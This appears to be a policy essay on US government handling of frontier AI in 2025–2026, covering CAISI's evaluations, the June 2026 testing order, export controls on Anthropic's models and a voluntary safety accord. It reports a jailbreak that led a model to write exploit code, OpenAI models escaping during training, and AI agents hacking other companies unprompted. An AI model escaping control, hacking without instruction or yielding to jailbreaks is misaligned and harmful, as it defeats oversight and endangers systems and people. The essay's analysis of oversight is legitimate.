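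Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd description of AISI, which could neither censor nor regulate anybody. The statement then gave CAISI six tasks, four of which involve evaluating AI systems or developing ways to do so. The other two are to help industry write voluntary standards and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

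The wording on risk in CAISI's mandate is narrower than in Biden's order. CAISI is to make agreements with developers, test for dangers to national security and "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control, which Biden's order covered, is not on that list. The closest item in the mandate is a search for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior", which applies only to adversaries' systems.

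The words "such as" in CAISI's mandate leave its list of risks open. Loss of control probably didn't count as a "demonstrable" risk in 2025, when most of the evidence for it came from contrived experiments. It has been easier to count as one since OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, and an official who wanted CAISI to study such behaviour could have it do so under its existing mandate.

The foreign role also changed, though less than Lutnick implied. In November 2024 the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The network still publishes guidance on testing, but NIST now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. CAISI also continued to test models with its British counterpart, which had replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

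CAISI got a third name in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes NASA's rush to comply, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The center's official NIST page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It repeats the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still doesn't list loss of control. The new name is therefore no sign that officials have begun preparing for machines that surpass people.

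Observers disagreed from the start about how much the first renaming mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group wanted the institute to survive, so it had good reason to stress continuity. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported more attention to the potential of commercial AI alongside continued evaluation of safety and vulnerabilities. The mandate alone doesn't show who was right, because its six tasks would suit either a serious testing programme or a small trade office that runs a few benchmarks.

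### What CAISI has tested

CAISI has done much more than a trade office would. In NIST's December 2025 recruitment notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the centre counted seventeen tasks from the Action Plan and described tests of whether models can find software vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and design biological molecules. By June 2026 it had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release and for joint research. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that officials had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* cites NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models never released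 to the public.

CAISI's published evaluations are of a different kind, as its work on GLM-5.2 shows. The Chinese company Z.ai released this open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers ran it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, in software, science and knowledge, and mathematics, and compared its scores with those of other leading models and with Z.ai's own claims. In the full report, NIST (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. The report also covers Z.ai's finances, including its 2025 revenue of $105 million and the rise in its market value from $7 billion to $65 billion since it listed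 its shares.

An earlier CAISI evaluation, in April 2026, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the US frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the model was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive depending on the task.

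Officials would want figures like these whether or not they feared frontier AI, because the figures show how far ahead America is and what its competitors charge, so they do little to show which of the two readings is right. A joint American and British test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes closer to frontier risk because it examined a form of misuse, how well the model could attack computer systems. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two countries' institutes tested it between those dates, when the result could still have mattered. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was well below the latest frontier models in cyber ability.

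All the model evaluations that NIST lists since AISI was renamed CAISI are of Chinese systems. In 2024, AISI and its British counterpart published a joint test of an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The public can now read CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek but has no comparable account of what CAISI found in unreleased American models, or of whether a developer changed anything as a result. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report on a model's ability to make pathogens would be dangerous, but it makes the tests most relevant to frontier risk the hardest for outsiders to trust.

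CAISI returned to loss of control in October 2026, when it issued joint guidance on AI incidents with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA (NSA, 2026). *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The guidance deals with training and evaluation, the stage at which OpenAI's models had escaped three months before. A rogue agent is a small case of loss of control, and the agencies issued the guidance within five weeks of Trump's posts calling an AI takeover a hoax. It is the best single piece of evidence that technical staff can work on a danger the president ridicules, provided they treat it as a security incident.

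### Whether the work cost anything

An accelerationist can reply that the administration gave up nothing it wanted, since the recommendations are not binding and companies volunteer for the tests. The small budget supports this objection. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a software vendor's blog post, puts federal funding for NIST's AI measurement work, of which CAISI is only one part, at $55 million. That is about half of what Z.ai earned in 2025, and less than a fifth of the $293 million the post gives for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission.

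Agencies carried out a fair amount of the plan. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 in response to the plan. More than 400 people attended, and the findings came out in November, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST has organised its AI consortium into six task groups on measurement and evaluation. CAISI also agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate models before federal offices buy them.

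Other work is unfinished. NIST's bulletin on the workshop still lists updating its main guide to incident response as future work. Its guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much more people can do with a model than without one, is a draft open for comment until February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies are a standard way to measure misuse risk, though CAISI has also used the term for studies of productivity at work. The biosecurity item, the only one of the main actions that uses the verb "require", started poorly. Trump had already told the White House science office in May 2025 to revise the federal rules on DNA screening within 90 days, and the office missed that deadline.

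Closing AISI would have been easier than keeping it, because no statute protected the institute and Trump's staff were cutting Biden's programmes throughout 2025. Its survival and larger workload are therefore evidence against the view that the administration considered frontier risk a fiction. They are weaker evidence that officials gave frontier risk a high priority, because AI companies had their own reasons to want CAISI. One friendly federal office that tests models and writes voluntary standards is more convenient for them than fifty state regulators, and Lutnick had described CAISI as industry's main point of contact with the government.

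CAISI's position also remains fragile. Lutnick could remake the institute by announcement, and so could a successor. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 16 June, would give the work a legal basis by requiring the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days of enactment. Until this bill or a similar one passes, CAISI depends on the secretary's support and the companies' cooperation. Its voluntary agreements give it no power to delay a release, whatever its testers find.

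## What the government did about powerful models in 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, took two AI models off the market three days after their release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law to do this, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI models. The dispute that led to both actions began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

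### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The company gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, raised the idea of licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

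The White House settled on a voluntary review of up to 90 days and invited the leaders of five technology companies to a signing on 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Trump called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. Sacks had phoned him that morning and, in one official's words, "derailed it". Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Days earlier, some of his own supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies, had urged him to make testing mandatory.

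Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, which set a period of 30 days instead of 90. A practical argument for the shorter period was that six models had once come out within three months, as the policy analyst Neil Chilson had pointed out.

Most of the order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave agencies 60 days to set up two things:

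- The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Agencies were to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials.

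The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though many accounts say it ends at public release. Trump's order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

Section 3(c) does not allow "this section" to be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, but it does not limit any power that officials hold under other laws.

### The export-control directive

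Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

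The letter was an "is informed" notice. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security normally controls exports through published rules, but it can also notify a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters obtained the letter, and Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, reports that the stated reason for the directive was concern that Chinese or Russian military intelligence could exploit the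 models.

The legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. If an American company hands controlled technology to a foreigner in Ohio, the regulations treat that as an export to the foreigner's home country. But someone using Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to call that a release of technology. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Commerce's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own on the answers. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

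Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had prompted the concern by finding a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change.

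Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether. His post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

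OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company the go-ahead for a broad launch. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing, despite the order's disclaimer.

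Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers and whether companies may share those models with other governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

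### The White House Accord

By September the government faced a different problem, because AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies without being told to. On 29 September Trump signed a safety agreement with six companies. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The agreement's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

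The companies promised controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An outside auditor is to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board is to review what the internal and external auditors find.

The accord carries no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". AP noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. In December the companies added deadlines, agreeing to hire their auditors by the end of the month and setting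 dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The government's supervisory role is loosely defined. Ten days before the signing, Trump announced an "AI Force", now called the Super Intelligence Force. At the signing, he spoke of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and one official to oversee the accord. A president can create such bodies on his own, but they could punish a company only under an existing law.

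### Whether voluntary testing is a safety policy

CSIS read the June order as proof that accelerationists "still rule the roost". The largest developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. Frazier and Rozenshtein had drawn a similar conclusion from the cancelled signing, writing that this administration's policy would go no further than voluntary review.

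Lutnick exceeded that ceiling seventeen days after they published that. Others had expected something similar. The Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls its author's argument, made when Trump signed the order, that the order was really setting up involuntary preapproval. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also predicted that every frontier developer would take part, whatever the order called it.

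Testing contributes to safety if a bad result can change what happens next. By that standard, the government's actions in June were a safety policy, at least for cyberattacks. Officials learned of a possible weakness in Fable, and the model stayed offline until Anthropic had fixed it. They also saw GPT-5.6 before its release, and OpenAI narrowed the launch. Biden's order did less, since it only required reports.

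But that force came from the export-control letter and from OpenAI's knowledge of what had just happened to a competitor, not from the framework. A developer planning its next model can't look up the standard it must meet, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same standard to every company. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of any trusted process for evaluating models, which leaves the government with emergency controls and private pressure.

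Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) is more hopeful about the order, arguing in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that it created the structure a workable system would need and failed only by leaving participation voluntary. This seems right about the parts that take longest to build. The NSA now has to maintain a benchmark and a way of deciding which models matter, and Congress could later attach a legal duty to both. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of oversight also considered the order a step in the right direction, but was dismayed that officials had bypassed it in favor of "the fastest and least answerable instrument".

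### Danger, foreign access or a quarrel

The administration and Anthropic agree that somebody found a jailbreak but disagree about how much it mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. Sacks, defending the directive from outside the government, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although he had spent a year calling it alarmist. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

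Anthropic had reason to suspect that the directive was revenge. The Pentagon had been fighting the company since February and had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as showing he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the building "forever". The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

Officials also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which is the best evidence that revenge was not the whole explanation. OpenAI was on good terms with the White House. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had no reason to hold back its main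 rival. They also lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, once it had made a technical change that CAISI could test.

Concern about foreign access, the official reason, doesn't fully explain the government's actions. Export law applies only to foreigners, so the letter would have had to focus on them even if Lutnick was equally worried about criminals in the United States. Officials also limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners, which shut out nearly all Americans too. That makes sense only if they feared what anyone could do with the model, or at least wanted to give defenders time to prepare.

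The most likely explanation is that officials were truly alarmed about cyberattacks and that the feud made them quicker to use force. They sent OpenAI a request but gave Anthropic an order, though Anthropic had apparently turned down a request first. It is harder to judge whether the alarm was well founded, because the government never published its evidence and Anthropic had the most to gain from its own finding that weaker models could do the same thing. If that finding is correct, officials were responding to a real kind of danger but had picked a poor example of it.

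### Misuse and loss of control

Everything the government did in June concerned misuse. The NSA's benchmark measures cyber ability, so the framework would not cover a model that deceived its testers, or one that was unusually good at designing pathogens, if it was mediocre at hacking. The Action Plan had called for tests of pathogen design. In the Fable jailbreak, people got around the model's safeguards, and there was no suggestion that the model had aims of its own.

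The two dangers overlap. The OpenAI models that escaped in July needed hacking skill to do it, so a benchmark that identifies the models best at hacking will also identify many of those most able to escape, though it won't measure whether they are inclined to.

The accord comes closer to addressing loss of control. The companies agreed to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Trump signed both provisions two weeks after dismissing the whole subject. The auditors' task will be much harder than it sounds, because they can check whether a company has controls far more easily than they can check what a model would do unobserved.

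So the government has used compulsion against misuse but relied on promises for loss of control. An accelerationist can fairly say that Trump gave up nothing by signing the promises, and that on the same day he said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Safety advocates can point out that, because of the summer's incidents, the president at least signed a document that covers loss of control. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", because the consequences of such incidents will grow as models improve.

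### Executive discretion

A third reading is that the administration mainly wants to keep control of the decisions, and that its views about AI are secondary. Neither of the other two readings explains the whole year well. If accelerationists were in charge, Lutnick would not have shut down a leading American product, and security officials would probably have produced written standards by now.

In Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, legal scholar J. Benton Heath argues that the June order continued Trump's existing way of governing. In his account, Trump controls points that others have to pass through, such as access to money, goods or information, and uses them to reward allies and punish enemies while avoiding ordinary rulemaking and the courts. His best example is the undefined "trusted partners". Officials and a few large developers choose who gets the newest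 models early, using unpublished criteria, and one law firm was soon advising companies to approach agencies to improve their chances of being chosen. Heath thinks this arrangement would suit the leading companies, which could use it to entrench their position.

The companies liked the government's improvised interventions less than Heath expected. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at frontier developers told Politico the interventions were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Their complaint is consistent with Heath's claim that insiders gain only while they are confident of their influence, because none of them could be confident of it after 12 June.

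Conner worries more about political abuse. Under secret rules, he points out, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that they have done so, and he accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic asked for much the same on the night it lost its models, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

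The administration describes its method as partnership. Officials contrasted the June order with Biden's "top-down" approach and said that Trump works "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence while keeping America's lead. Partnership is a fair description of the accord and of the order as written. Sacks's argument that officials acted as a last resort after Anthropic refused to cooperate is a better defence of the directive.

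Heath's reading has its own weakness, because almost anything a president does without Congress will fit it. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so even an administration that preferred rules would have had to improvise when Amazon's report came in. Two facts suggest that this administration also prefers to improvise. In December 2025, Trump told his advisers to draft a bill to override state AI laws, but his June order asks for no legislation on frontier models. And no gap in the law prevented officials from publishing the framework once they had finished it.
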